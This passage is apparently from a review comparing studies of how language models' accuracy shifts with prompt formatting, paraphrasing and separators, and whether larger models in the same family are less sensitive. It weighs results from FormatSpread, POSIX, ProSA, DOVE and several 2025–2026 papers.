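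The effect of the scoring method is visible in five tasks with five-option problems. Llama-2-70B scored between 20% and 28% on all of them with both its best and worst formats, close to the 20% expected from guessing, and its spreads were 7 points or less. GPT-3.5's best scores were similar, between 24% and 30%, but its lowest score was 1%, and its spread was larger than Llama's on all five tasks. A model that guesses among valid options would hardly ever score that low, so GPT-3.5 was probably giving answers that did not match any option. Llama looks steadier on these tasks largely because it couldn't solve the problems and option ranking kept its scores near chance.

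### Did compression make the 70B model more sensitive?

Sclar and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-parameter model to 4 bits per parameter so that it would fit on a single Nvidia A100 processor. At that size it takes about 35 gigabytes, compared with about 140 at the usual 16 bits. The compression rounds the parameters, which changes the model slightly. If it also makes the model more sensitive to format, the results exaggerate the sensitivity of the uncompressed model.

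There is some evidence that compressing a model can make it more sensitive to the order of options. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) compressed two small Qwen3 models and measured how often reordering the options in a multiple-choice question changed the model's choice. This share rose from 0.42 at 16 bits to 0.64 at 4 bits in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, and from 0.28 to 0.34 in the model with 1.7 billion. Accuracy also fell, by 14.3 and 5.6 points, and the researchers estimate that this loss is enough to account for the extra changes of answer.

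Rounding probably affected Llama-2-70B much less than the two models Khan and colleagues tested, which were about a hundredth and a fortieth of its size. They used the simplest rounding method, and the larger of their models was less affected. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, tested a more refined 4-bit method from bitsandbytes, the software library that Sclar and colleagues used. It changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points across four models and four benchmarks, and by at most 0.8 points for Llama-2-7B. Switching between three prompt templates changed accuracy on MMLU by 2 to 10 points, although some of that could be chance because each template was tested on only 50 questions.

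Compression could change a model's sensitivity without changing its average accuracy, so these results don't show whether it contributed to the spread. But compression that lowers a 7B model's accuracy by less than a point is unlikely to be the main cause of a median spread of 17.1 points at 70B. One could test this directly by running Llama-2-7B on the same formats at 16 bits and 4 bits and comparing the spreads.

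### A different format can reverse the order of two sizes

Format also affects accuracy comparisons between model sizes. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases in which either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points on a task. The probability that the other model would lead by at least 2 points with a different format was 0.141, or about one in seven. It was 0.140 for Llama-2-7B and Falcon-7B, which are about the same size.

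Many of these reversals were too large to be sampling error. In 76% of reversals between the 13B and 70B models, each model's lead was statistically significant on tests of 1,000 questions. Two researchers could therefore compare the same two models on the same task, choose different formats, and get statistically significant results that disagree about which model is better.

The reversals show that, on these tasks, the gain in accuracy from 13 to 70 billion parameters is often small enough for the choice of format to cancel it. A format can change the order by hurting only the 13B model or only the 70B model, so the reversals are not evidence of which model is more sensitive.

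A format that suits a small model may also not suit a larger one. When one format gave Llama-2-7B higher accuracy than another, it did the same for Llama-2-13B in only 57.5% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Between Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the figure was 61.1%. Some of these reversals are noise, since many pairs of formats differ very little in accuracy. Still, if the larger Llama had the same weaknesses as the smaller one in a milder form, one would expect the same formats to do worse on both models more often.

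### Looking for causes in the 7B model

Sclar and colleagues investigated why some tasks are more sensitive than others, mostly with Llama-2-7B. They ran 500 formats on each of 31 tasks and checked whether any single element of a format predicted accuracy. The separator after a field's name and the style of option labels mattered most. At least two of the available choices gave clearly different ranges of accuracy on 43% and 45% of tasks respectively, compared with 3% for letter case. Still, in one format for one task, changing only the field names from capitals to lower case raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4%. No separator or label style was reliably good across tasks, and prompt length was mostly a poor predictor of spread.

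The researchers also examined Llama-2-7B's internal representation of each prompt. The model converts text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and they took the list of 4,096 numbers that the last layer produces just before the answer begins. They collected these lists for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats and reduced each list to the 100 combinations of numbers that varied most. Then they trained a separate program, called a classifier, to identify the prompt's format from those 100 values.

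The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks, compared with 10% for guessing. Information about colons and line breaks was therefore still present just before the model answered, even though it didn't affect what the right answer was. This alone doesn't mean that the format affects the model's answer, because a model could carry the information without using it.

To test for a connection, the researchers reduced each list further, to two values, and compared the classifier's accuracy on each task with the task's spread. Spread tended to be larger on tasks where the classifier could still recognise the formats easily. The correlation was 0.424 with one solved example and 0.555 with five, so format separability accounts for about 18% and 31% of the variation in spread between tasks. The researchers call separability and spread "moderately" correlated when they report the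 result, which is more accurate than the "highly correlated" in their discussion.

This may partly explain sensitivity, since a layout change that shifts the model's internal state more can also change its answer more. If larger models separated formats less, we might expect them to be less sensitive to format. The researchers ran this analysis only on the 7B model, so they have no evidence on whether larger models separate formats less.

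### What it means that sensitivity "remains"

Sclar and colleagues' results support their claim that larger models remain sensitive to format. With Llama-2-70B, a quarter of the tasks had spreads of 29 points or more, and neither compression nor chance is likely to produce spreads that large so often.

But sensitivity can remain and still decline. If a task's spread fell from 30 points at 7B to 15 at 70B, it would still be large enough to distort a benchmark. The claim that sensitivity remains would also be true if the spread had risen to 45. The paper therefore conflicts with the view that size removes sensitivity, but not with ProSA's finding that larger models are more robust, if "more robust" means only that the effect is smaller.

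Measuring how spread changes with model size would require calculating the difference in spread between sizes on each task, then reporting the average over the 53 tasks with a margin of error. All the models would need the same formats, scoring method and numerical precision. The main experiment came close to this for the 7B and 13B models but did not report the difference. Reporting how many individual answers changed would also help.

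The results also apply to a narrow group of models. The 70B model was a base model, but most people use instruction-tuned ones. Sclar and colleagues tested the effect of instruction tuning only on Falcon, at 7 billion parameters, so they could not examine whether instruction-tuned models become less sensitive to format as they grow.

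## Do POSIX and ProSA contradict each other about size?

POSIX and ProSA disagree much less in their results than in their abstracts, which emphasise different parts of a mixed set of findings. POSIX found that sensitivity mostly fell a little between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 but rose between two sizes of OLMo. ProSA found that Llama3-70B was the least sensitive model tested, but that three sizes of Qwen1.5 were almost equally sensitive. Each study therefore includes one family in which the larger model was usually less sensitive and another in which it was not.

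### What the POSIX experiments compared

Most of the POSIX results come from eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo. To study size, Chatterjee and colleagues added OLMo-1B and the base and chat versions of Llama-2-13B, which gave them three pairs of models that differ mainly in parameter count.

POSIX used 60 variants of each prompt, made up of 20 with spelling errors, 20 paraphrases and 20 with different templates. The spelling variants had errors in one, two, four or eight places, with five random versions of each. The paraphrases reworded the question, while the template variants changed only the text around it. For example, the label before the question could be Q, q, Question or QUESTION, followed by one, two or three colons, a dash or nothing. On MMLU, every template kept the option labels as (A), (B),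 (C) and (D). Some template variants go slightly beyond a format change as Sclar and colleagues define it, because replacing "Q" with "Question" changes a field's name.

POSIX measures how much the probabilities of a model's own responses shift between prompts. It calculates this index separately for each of three types of prompt change, using the original prompt and its 20 variants. A further set, called the mixture, contains 21 variants drawn equally from the three types.

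The test questions included about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, excluding some that GPT-3.5-Turbo flagged as violent or biased during paraphrasing. The researchers also sampled 5,000 open-ended requests from the Alpaca collection and 2,700 problems from 23 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, for which they varied only the template. None of the prompts used to compare model sizes included worked examples.

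### Llama 2 mostly improved with size and OLMo did not

The table gives the POSIX value of the smaller model and then the larger one. Higher values mean more sensitivity.

| Test and type of change | OLMo, 1B → 7B | Llama-2, 7B → 13B | Llama-2-chat, 7B → 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, spelling | 0.089 → 0.197 | 0.083 → 0.057 | 0.082 → 0.072 |
| MMLU, templates | 0.896 → 1.672 | 1.120 → 1.160 | 0.809 → 0.858 |
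| MMLU, paraphrases | 0.102 → 0.189 | 0.160 → 0.093 | 0.135 → 0.095 |
| MMLU, mixture | 0.602 → 1.134 | 0.821 → 0.677 | 0.444 → 0.438 |
| Alpaca, spelling | 0.257 → 0.355 | 0.146 → 0.141 | 0.246 → 0.222 |
| Alpaca, templates | 0.355 → 0.369 | 0.202 → 0.177 | 0.164 → 0.134 |
| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.185 → 0.281 | 0.252 → 0.225 | 0.660 → 0.592 |
| Alpaca, mixture | 0.358 → 0.448 | 0.271 → 0.249 | 0.500 → 0.461 |
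| BIG-Bench Hard, templates | 1.021 → 1.029 | 0.729 → 0.851 | 0.989 → 0.972 |

The larger Llama 2 model had the lower value in 15 of 18 comparisons. The mixture sets aren't independent evidence because they combine the same types of change as the other rows. Without them, the count is still 11 of 14. All three exceptions involve template changes on MMLU or BIG-Bench Hard, where each question has a right answer.

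On MMLU, sensitivity to paraphrases fell by 42% in the base model and 30% in the chat model, while sensitivity to templates rose by 4% and 6%. On Alpaca, sensitivity to every type of change fell, but only by 3% to 18%. In this family, extra parameters reduced sensitivity to rewording and spelling errors but did not clearly reduce sensitivity to the layout of multiple-choice questions.

POSIX values are easier to interpret as probability ratios. The index is the average per-token difference in log probability, and the models wrote five tokens in response to each MMLU question. When the prompts were paraphrases of each other, a typical response was about 2.2 times as probable after one prompt as after another for Llama-2-7B, and about 1.6 times for Llama-2-13B. When the prompts used different templates, the ratios were about 270 for the 7B model and 330 for the 13B model.

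Ratios would seldom reach the hundreds if the model were only dividing its probability between two options. The templates probably also changed the form of the reply, such as whether it began with a letter, a bracket or a phrase. POSIX counts a change of form even if the model chooses the same option, so the template values are weak evidence about whether the larger model chose the same option more consistently.

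OLMo's sensitivity index was higher for the 7B model than for the smaller one in all nine comparisons, though only slightly on BIG-Bench Hard. On MMLU, sensitivity to spelling errors more than doubled, and sensitivity to templates and paraphrases rose by more than 80%. Chatterjee and colleagues describe the 7B model as significantly more sensitive on MMLU and the two sizes as comparable on Alpaca, but the index for paraphrases rose by half on Alpaca. The larger Llama 2 model handled rewording better than the smaller one, but this pattern doesn't extend to OLMo.

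The researchers take these results as a sign that accuracy and sensitivity are separate properties, but they don't report the models' accuracy, so they can't show how the two are related. The OLMo result may arise because the 1B model had not learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Such a model may spread its probability over many continuations after every prompt, which leaves less room for large changes. A 7B model that strongly favours one reply after each prompt would have a higher index if that reply varied with the layout. Reporting accuracy and the average probability of the responses would help to test this hypothesis.

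### How large are the differences?

POSIX reports each average with a ± value. For paraphrases on MMLU, the averages are 0.160 ± 0.160 for Llama-2-7B and 0.093 ± 0.106 for Llama-2-13B. Chatterjee and colleagues don't explain the ± value, but it is probably the standard deviation across questions, because their box plots show how the index varies from one set of prompts to another.

If so, the differences between sizes of Llama 2 are small compared with the differences between questions. The fall of 0.067 for paraphrases is less than half the smaller model's standard deviation. The rise of 0.04 for templates, from 1.120 ± 0.377 to 1.160 ± 0.518, is about a tenth of the smaller model's standard deviation there. The two models' values must overlap heavily, and the larger model may well be more sensitive on many questions. OLMo's rise on the MMLU mixture is much larger, from 0.602 ± 0.170 to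 1.134 ± 0.286.

An average can be precise even when the standard deviation is large. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of an average is less than a hundredth of the standard deviation, so neither Llama 2 difference on MMLU is likely to be due to which questions happened to be in the test. But OLMo's rise of 0.008 on BIG-Bench Hard, measured on only 2,700 questions, could easily be chance.

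The choice of templates is a more serious source of uncertainty. Every question used the same 20 templates, so adding questions doesn't make the templates more representative. A different set of 20 could plausibly reverse a 4% difference.

### Training mattered as much as size

Llama-3-8B scored 0.641 on the MMLU mixture, compared with 0.821 for Llama-2-7B and 0.677 for Llama-2-13B. The newer model is about the same size as Llama-2-7B but was slightly less sensitive than Llama-2-13B. On paraphrases alone, Llama-3-8B scored 0.110, between the two Llama 2 models.

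Instruction tuning had even larger effects, in both directions. At 7 billion parameters, the chat version of Llama 2 was less sensitive than the base version to templates on MMLU (0.809 against 1.120), but much more sensitive to paraphrases on Alpaca (0.660 against 0.252). That difference of 0.408 is six times the improvement from the 7B chat model to the 13B one. Mistral's instruction-tuned model was more sensitive than its base model even to templates on MMLU (1.464 against 1.222).

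Developers usually train chat models on people's preferences between answers as well as on instructions. To isolate the effect of instructions, Chatterjee and colleagues trained the Mistral base model on FLAN, as they had with Llama 2. On MMLU, the model became less sensitive to templates (from 1.222 to 0.668) but more sensitive to paraphrases (from 0.108 to 0.187) and spelling errors (from 0.065 to 0.140). Llama 2 had also improved only on templates, which makes it more likely that FLAN's varied templates caused the improvement.

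ProSA tested only instruction-tuned models. Because tuning has such a large effect, the Llama 2 chat models are the best POSIX evidence to compare with it. The larger chat model had the lower value in eight of nine comparisons, which weakly supports the conclusion in ProSA's abstract.

### What ProSA found about size

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight instruction-tuned models on four datasets, with twelve prompts for each dataset. The datasets included multiple-choice questions and the HumanEval programming problems. The prompts varied the request around each question but not the question itself. POSIX instead mainly used paraphrases, which reword the question, and templates, which mostly alter labels and punctuation.

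ProSA measures sensitivity with PSS, the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. It reports in its abstract that larger models are more robust and that sensitivity varies between datasets and models.

The chart of PSS by model shows how much it varies. Llama3-70B was the steadiest of the eight. However, two much smaller models, Llama3-8B and InternLM2-7B from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also did well for their size. The results for Qwen1.5 were nearly flat at 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. (One passage of the paper refers to a 20-billion-parameter Qwen1.5, but the chart shows the 14-billion one.)

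The Llama 3 and Qwen1.5 results are the most informative about size because each compares models from one family. The larger Llama 3 has almost nine times as many parameters as the smaller one, and the largest Qwen1.5 has about ten times as many as the smallest. These similar increases in size went with a clear improvement in Llama 3 and almost none in Qwen1.5. Llama3-70B's result is good evidence that a large model can be comparatively steady, but it doesn't show that enlarging a model will make it steadier.

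Higher accuracy may explain part of the drop in sensitivity between the smaller and larger Llama 3 models. On HumanEval, the larger model's advantage over the smaller one was only about half as large when PSS was replaced with the brittleness score, which adjusts for accuracy. GPT-4o was both more accurate and more sensitive than Llama3-70B on that test, so more capable models are not always less sensitive.

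Size made even less difference to open-ended answers. Zhuo and colleagues had a stronger model judge the quality of these answers, and the larger models showed no consistent advantage in PSS. Sensitivity was especially high on complex reasoning tasks. Inconsistent judging may have hidden some effect of size. If it caused much of the measured variation, even a real improvement in the larger models would look small.

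On this kind of task, each study's results point the opposite way from its abstract. All eight POSIX values for Llama 2 on Alpaca were lower in the larger model, while ProSA found no consistent gain from size. The results don't directly contradict each other, because POSIX compares the probabilities of the first 30 tokens and ProSA's PSS compares the quality of whole answers. A larger model's opening words could vary less across prompts without the quality of its answers becoming more consistent.

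### The effect of worked examples

Both studies found that adding worked examples to a prompt reduces sensitivity. POSIX tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on MMLU with one, two and three examples. A single example lowered sensitivity for all 12 combinations of model and type of prompt change.

The size of the improvement varied greatly. For template changes, adding one example to the prompt reduced the index from 1.222 to 0.200 in the Mistral base model, but only from 1.464 to 1.387 in the instruction-tuned version. A second and third example usually made little further difference. In the Llama 2 base model, the index for template changes was 1.120 with no examples, 0.513 with one, 0.482 with two and 0.554 with three.

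For Llama 2, adding one example to the prompt reduced sensitivity more than moving from the 7B to the 13B model. The example lowered the 7B base model's sensitivity to paraphrases from 0.160 to 0.035, while the 13B model without examples scored 0.093. It also halved the 7B model's sensitivity to templates, which was no lower in the 13B model. A likely reason is that an example shows the model what form the answer should take, so the model relies less on the prompt's layout.

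POSIX tested prompts with examples only on 7B models, so it can't show whether larger models benefit more from them. ProSA found that larger Qwen1.5 models did gain more from extra examples. Qwen1.5 models of different sizes may therefore look equally sensitive with few or no examples but differ when each prompt has several.

Examples seem to reduce prompt sensitivity in general. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* measured 50 models in a different way and also found a clear drop.

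### Can confidence explain an effect of size?

Zhuo and colleagues propose that prompt sensitivity reflects a lack of confidence. They base this on three models whose decoding confidence (the probability a model gives to the text it produces) was highest on the questions with the lowest PSS.

This comparison of questions within each model leaves open whether larger models are more confident than smaller ones.

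Greater confidence would not always lead to fewer changed answers. Suppose a small model gives option A of a two-option question a probability of 0.60 after one prompt and 0.45 after another. Its answer changes from A to B, and the odds of A against B fall from 1.5 to about 0.82.

Now suppose a larger model's log-odds, the logarithms of these odds, are three times the small model's. It gives A a probability of 0.77 after the first prompt and 0.35 after the second. It is more confident than the small model both times, but its answer still changes from A to B. PSS is the same for both models, but POSIX triples from about 0.30 to 0.91.

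The answer changes less often only if the model's preference for one option grows faster than the prompt's effect. This example also shows how OLMo's POSIX values could rise with size without more answers changing.

Experiments by Liu and Chu suggest that prompts have a large effect in small models. They combined ProSA's twelve prompts with 500 questions from each of several datasets and examined the raw score a model gives to a possible next token, before it converts the scores into probabilities. The choice of prompt explained more of the variation in this score than the choice of question did, except in two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They tested eleven models, none with more than 4 billion parameters, so whether this holds for much larger models is unknown. A large change in the raw score also doesn't always change the answer, because a prompt can raise or lower the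 scores of all the options together.

*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues, 2026) later found only a modest link between the confidence of MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, and how steady its answers were when the prompt was reworded. The task was to decide whether patients' records supported particular instructions from clinicians. The study measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely answers, and steadiness by how often three paraphrases of the prompt changed the answer.

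The gap was usually close to its maximum of 1 in cases where the answer never changed, and was smaller and more varied where the answer changed more often. But the rank correlation between confidence and stability was only 0.204, where 1 is a perfect match. Its p-value was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. The test used at most 100 cases, and three paraphrases allow only four possible rates of change, so it could have missed a stronger relationship.

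Accuracy didn't reliably predict steadiness either. Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared many prompts for Llama 3 70B and found that prompts with similar accuracy had very different rates of changed answers. Confidence and knowledge may well help make some larger models steadier, but even a large model that performs well with one prompt can change many of its answers after a paraphrase.

### How far the findings conflict

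POSIX and ProSA mostly tested different size ranges. POSIX covers increases from 1 to 7 billion parameters and from 7 to 13 billion, while ProSA's comparisons within families start at 7 or 8 billion and reach 70 or 72 billion. They overlap only between about 7 and 14 billion. In that range, Llama 2 became modestly less sensitive to most types of prompt change, and Qwen1.5's sensitivity hardly changed. Llama 3 showed the clearest drop in sensitivity and OLMo the clearest rise, each in a range that only one study tested.

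The abstracts also make claims of different strength. POSIX says that increasing the parameter count does not necessarily reduce sensitivity. One family that fails to improve is enough to support this, even if most families do improve. ProSA describes a general tendency for larger models to be less sensitive, which can hold despite exceptions such as Qwen1.5. The claims would conflict only if POSIX meant that size has no effect, or if ProSA meant that a larger model is always less sensitive.

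Later papers summarise ProSA differently. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* cites it as evidence that larger models are "comparatively more robust", while Kolbeinsson and colleagues cite it as showing that larger models are "not uniformly more robust". Both can be true, but the second description fits ProSA's chart better because it allows for exceptions like Qwen1.5.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues' results are similarly mixed. On the question about patients' records, larger models tended to be more accurate and steadier. But there were exceptions when they tuned each model's prompts for accuracy. Meta's Llama-4 Maverick has roughly 20 times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, yet it was steadier on only one of three tasks. On that task, judging whether a model's response was correct, paraphrases changed 23% of Maverick's answers and 45% of GPT-OSS-20B's. On the records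 question, paraphrases changed 31% of Maverick's answers and 25% of GPT-OSS-20B's.

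## Do larger models of the same family react less to formatting changes?

In studies of layout since FormatSpread, larger models have mostly been less sensitive to formatting than smaller models of the same family, or about equally sensitive, and only a few have been clearly more sensitive. Most of the clear improvements come from tests in which researchers ranked the permitted answers by probability. When models had to write their answers, the larger ones were rarely less sensitive than the smaller ones.

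### Falcon and Llama 2 in 2024

In *Mind Your Format*, Voronov, Wolf and Ryabinin (2024) tested 21 models with 0.77 to 70 billion parameters on four short-text classification tasks. They built templates from four parts: a label for the text, a label or phrase for the answer, a separator between the two, and a separator between worked examples. These parts combine into 216 templates for SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Some of the changes affect wording as well as layout. For example, "sentiment: positive" can become "It was positive."

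Each model ran with ten random templates for each of three sets of worked examples, and its answer was the category it gave the highest probability. On DBPedia, a test of topic classification, accuracy varied much less in larger models. With four examples, the standard deviation of accuracy was 23 points for Falcon-1B, 18 for Falcon-7B and 6 for Falcon-40B. For Llama 2, it fell from 9 points at 13B to 5 at 70B, and on TREC, a test of classifying questions, it fell from 14 to 6. But on SST-2 with two examples, size made little difference. The standard deviation was 17, 16 and 17 points for the three Falcon models, from smallest to largest, and 17 and 14 for the two Llama 2 models.

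These standard deviations also include the effect of changing the worked examples, so a larger model might have a lower figure partly because it depends less on which examples the prompt contains. Voronov and colleagues stress that the problem persists at every size, since the standard deviation was as much as 35% of average accuracy even in the largest models.

They also ran 30 templates on each model and compared the ten best for every pair of models. Two random sets of ten would share three or four templates on average. Only a few pairs of models shared seven or more, and models of the same family often did best with different templates. FormatSpread found similar results with Llama 2.

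Averaging a model's predictions over five templates helped the largest models most reliably. On SST-2, it cut the standard deviation to 1 point in Falcon-40B and Llama-2-70B, but only to 7 in Falcon-1B and 9 in Llama-2-13B. The large models were as sensitive to single templates as the small ones, but averaging removed most of their errors.

### Ranking options or writing the answer

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, repeated much of the FormatSpread design with newer models. They used 52 tasks chosen by the same criteria, two fixed worked examples, and ten formats that varied letter case, separators, spacing and option labels. They scored each model both by option ranking and by whether its written answer, after some tidying, exactly matched the correct one.

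The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across formats, in percentage points, averaged over the tasks.

| Family and sizes | Option ranking | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B → 3B → 8B | 4.5 → 4.5 → 3.0 | 5.5 → 6.5 → 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B → 3B → 7B | 4.0 → 4.0 → 2.0 | 6.0 → 6.0 → 7.0 |
| Gemma 2, 2B → 9B | 3.0 → 1.5 | 14.0 → 16.0 |

With option ranking, the largest model in each family was the least affected by formatting changes. In Llama and Qwen, all of the improvement came between 3 billion parameters and 7 or 8 billion. Higher accuracy doesn't explain this improvement, because the largest models were right only 63% to 67% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for variation.

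The improvement disappeared in all three families when the models had to write their answers. The marking method matters because Gemma-2-9B, for example, had a typical accuracy of 66% with option ranking but 55% with written answers, so it often ranked the right option first but wrote something that didn't match. Some formats evidently caused this mismatch more than others.

Training on varied formats did not reliably reduce spread either. Seleznyov and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters in each of the eight models on examples in many formats. Accuracy rose, but spread fell significantly in only one model. This counts somewhat against the idea, suggested by the POSIX experiments with FLAN, that varied training prompts make models less sensitive to prompt changes. But the added training was brief, with only one pass through the data.

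The researchers also compared two much larger models with two small ones on ten of the tasks:

| Model | Accuracy | Average spread |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3% | 16.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.5% | 19.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.1% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.4% | 3.2 points |

GPT-4.1 was barely more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B, yet its spread was a sixth as large, so higher accuracy can't be the main reason for the smaller spread. On some tasks, however, the large models' spread still reached 8 to 10 points. Combining each model's answers across five formats by vote reduced the average spread to 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 1.8 for GPT-4.1.

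Seleznyov and colleagues take the comparison as a sign that scaling improves robustness. It is weaker evidence about size than the family comparisons because the models are unrelated, and OpenAI has not published GPT-4.1's parameter count. The prompts for the two large models also included an instruction, in capital letters, to output only the answer. This should reduce replies in an unexpected form, which were a large part of the problem for Gemma.

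Multiple-choice results may not carry over to longer answers. In a poster about the study, Seleznyov and colleagues add results for written solutions to maths problems, comparing two decoding methods (ways of choosing the model's words). Which method was less sensitive to format depended on the model, and one could be twice as sensitive as the other.

### The character between worked examples

Su and colleagues tried 30 separators between worked examples, including the comma, the hash sign and the line break, and scored the open models by how they ranked the answer options. Their results for the two sizes of Llama 3.1 are mixed, though they conclude that the larger model is no steadier than the smaller one.

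They also tested a simple remedy, adding a prompt line that names the separator. The table gives the spread between the best and worst separator with and without that line, calculated from the accuracies they list.

| Benchmark | 8B → 70B, separator not named | 8B → 70B, separator named |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 18.3 → 16.1 points | 17.5 → 16.5 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.8 → 2.6 points | 6.4 → 1.7 points |
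| CommonsenseQA | 29.1 → 40.0 points | 46.4 → 17.9 points |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the larger model's spread was less than half the smaller one's. On MMLU, the two spreads were close. The larger model did clearly worse only on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and naming the separator reversed that result.

The reversal probably has to do with the small model's low initial accuracy. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so guessing gives 20%. Without the extra line, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 30% across separators and was close to guessing with most of them, so its accuracy could not fall much further. The 70B model averaged 52%, so a bad separator could lower its accuracy more. Once the prompt named the separator, the 8B model's average rose to 58%, and its spread rose too, because it could now do the task with some separators but not others. The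 70B model averaged 78% and did reasonably well with all of them.

The extra 11 points of spread at 70B are poor evidence that larger models handle separators worse, because the gap may be due to the small model mostly failing the task. The MMLU result is harder to dismiss, since the larger model averaged 74% there and still lost up to 16 points when a single character changed.

Training also seems to matter a great deal. Su and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama further on a public collection of instructions, using the usual line break as the separator throughout. Its accuracy on MMLU then varied by only 1.2 points across the same 30 separators, against 16 points or more for the two larger Llamas. Using random separators in the training data instead gave a slightly larger spread of 2.2 points. They don't report the model's spread before this training, so the size of the improvement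 is unknown, but a model with 3 billion parameters can evidently be much steadier than one with 70 billion.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had the largest MMLU spread, at 45.6 points, but two separators account for most of it. Accuracy was 33% with a question mark and 49% with a colon. With the other 28 characters it ranged from 61% to 79%, a spread of about 18 points. The researchers had to score GPT-4o with a program that searched its written answers for an answer letter, so its spread isn't comparable with those of the Llama models.

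### Thousands of variants per question

Habba, Arviv and colleagues built *DOVE*, the largest collection of this kind, with more than 250 million model outputs. They wrote each of 7,800 multiple-choice questions in over 6,500 ways, combining six styles of option label, seven separators between options, six option orders, 13 phrasings of the instruction, and either zero or five worked examples. The models they tested included Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

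The study found large effects in every model but reports no trend with size. Its headline score ranges combine the effects of layout, phrasing and option order, so they can't show how any one family responds to layout alone. OLMo scored from 1% to 99% on a single dataset, but such extremes are partly due to chance, because the study used thousands of variants and only 100 questions per dataset.

But Habba and colleagues have published the individual outputs, and the three Llama models answered the same variants. So other researchers could hold the phrasing and order fixed and calculate how sensitivity to labels and separators changes across the three sizes, including how many answers flip.

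### Multiple-choice questions about images

In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models that accept images as well as text on five sets of multiple-choice questions about pictures. They combined four styles of option label (A, a, 1 and I), four kinds of punctuation around the label and three separators between options, for 48 formats in total. The prompts contained no worked examples. The researchers also asked each question with the options in rotated orders, to keep a preference for, say, the first option from affecting the results.

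They compared model sizes on one of the five sets, V*Bench, which uses high-resolution images.

| Model | Average accuracy | Lowest to highest | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.4% | 72.7% to 81.7% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 80.5% | 78.9% to 81.5% | 2.7 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.4% | 32.3% to 36.3% | 3.9 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45.1% | 41.8% to 47.7% | 5.9 points |
| GPT-5.2-nano | 59.7% | 57.2% to 61.4% | 4.2 points |
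| GPT-5.2-mini | 70.1% | 67.6% to 71.8% | 4.2 points |

The paper's text reports that the variation for Qwen fell from 7.1 to 2.6 points, which doesn't match the accuracies in its table, but the fall was more than 60% by either set of figures. The two Qwen models had almost the same best score, so the larger one's advantage came mainly from the formats that lowered the smaller one's accuracy. Even so, the smaller model (7B) was more accurate with 7 of the 48 formats.

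In Gemma-3, by contrast, the spread was 50% larger in the larger model. The smaller model was also weak here, with an accuracy of 34%. It was probably guessing at many of the questions, which tends to keep the spread small. The larger model was still more accurate than the smaller one with all 48 formats.

Going from GPT-5.2 nano to mini raised overall accuracy across all formats by 10 points but left the spread unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish these models' parameter counts, so it's unknown how much larger mini is. All three comparisons use a single benchmark, and changes as small as Gemma's 2 points could look different on another.

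Rosenthal and colleagues traced part of the sensitivity to the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens for the model. When a prompt contains "(A)", some tokenizers join the opening bracket and the letter into one token, so the model never receives the plain "A" that it has to give as its answer. In four of the seven models, average accuracy was 5% to 43% lower with formats that caused this. Gemma-3's tokenizer always kept the letter separate, and Gemma-3 varied least in the main experiment.

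This is one reason size alone may not help. Models in a family usually share a tokenizer, so a larger model gets the same joined tokens and can only learn to handle them better. Training can evidently teach a model to do this, since joined tokens lowered accuracy by 18% in Qwen2-VL but not at all in its successor, Qwen2.5-VL, even though the joined token differed from the plain letter about as much in both. The tokenizer can't explain why the larger Gemma-3 was more sensitive, since no format affected it in this way.

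### Newer models in 2026

Two studies from July 2026 tested more recent or larger models, but neither followed one family across three sizes. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions into five "wrappers", such as a bare question, a request for an answer in JSON, and a request for reasoning followed by an answer. These change the required form of the answer, so they test more than layout. Averaged over seven tasks, the spread across wrappers was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, 22 for Mistral-7B, 55 for Gemma-2-9B and 76 for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters.

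The largest model was by far the steadiest, but among the other three, the smaller models were steadier, and each comes from a different developer. Most of the variation came from answers that the marking program could not read. When prompted for JSON, Phi-4 usually ignored the instructions and added formatting marks around its answer, and the program could read only 2.8% of its replies. Gemma-2-9B also did badly when Seleznyov and colleagues made it write its answers, so this weakness appears in two independent tests. Mehta treats size as a confound and doesn't claim a trend.

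*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters, along with Claude and Gemini models, on long documents written as headed lists, plain lines, prose or tables. The two Qwen models are too close in size to reveal a trend. The models recalled facts almost perfectly in every format up to at least 64,000 tokens of text. Beyond that, recall differed between formats, by as much as 48 points in one model at 128,000 tokens. The differences were largest as each model neared the longest text it could handle.

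If this holds more widely, a larger model may seem less sensitive to formatting on a given test because the test is easier for it, and the sensitivity could return on a task that is hard enough for the model.

### How many comparisons fall, rise or stay flat?

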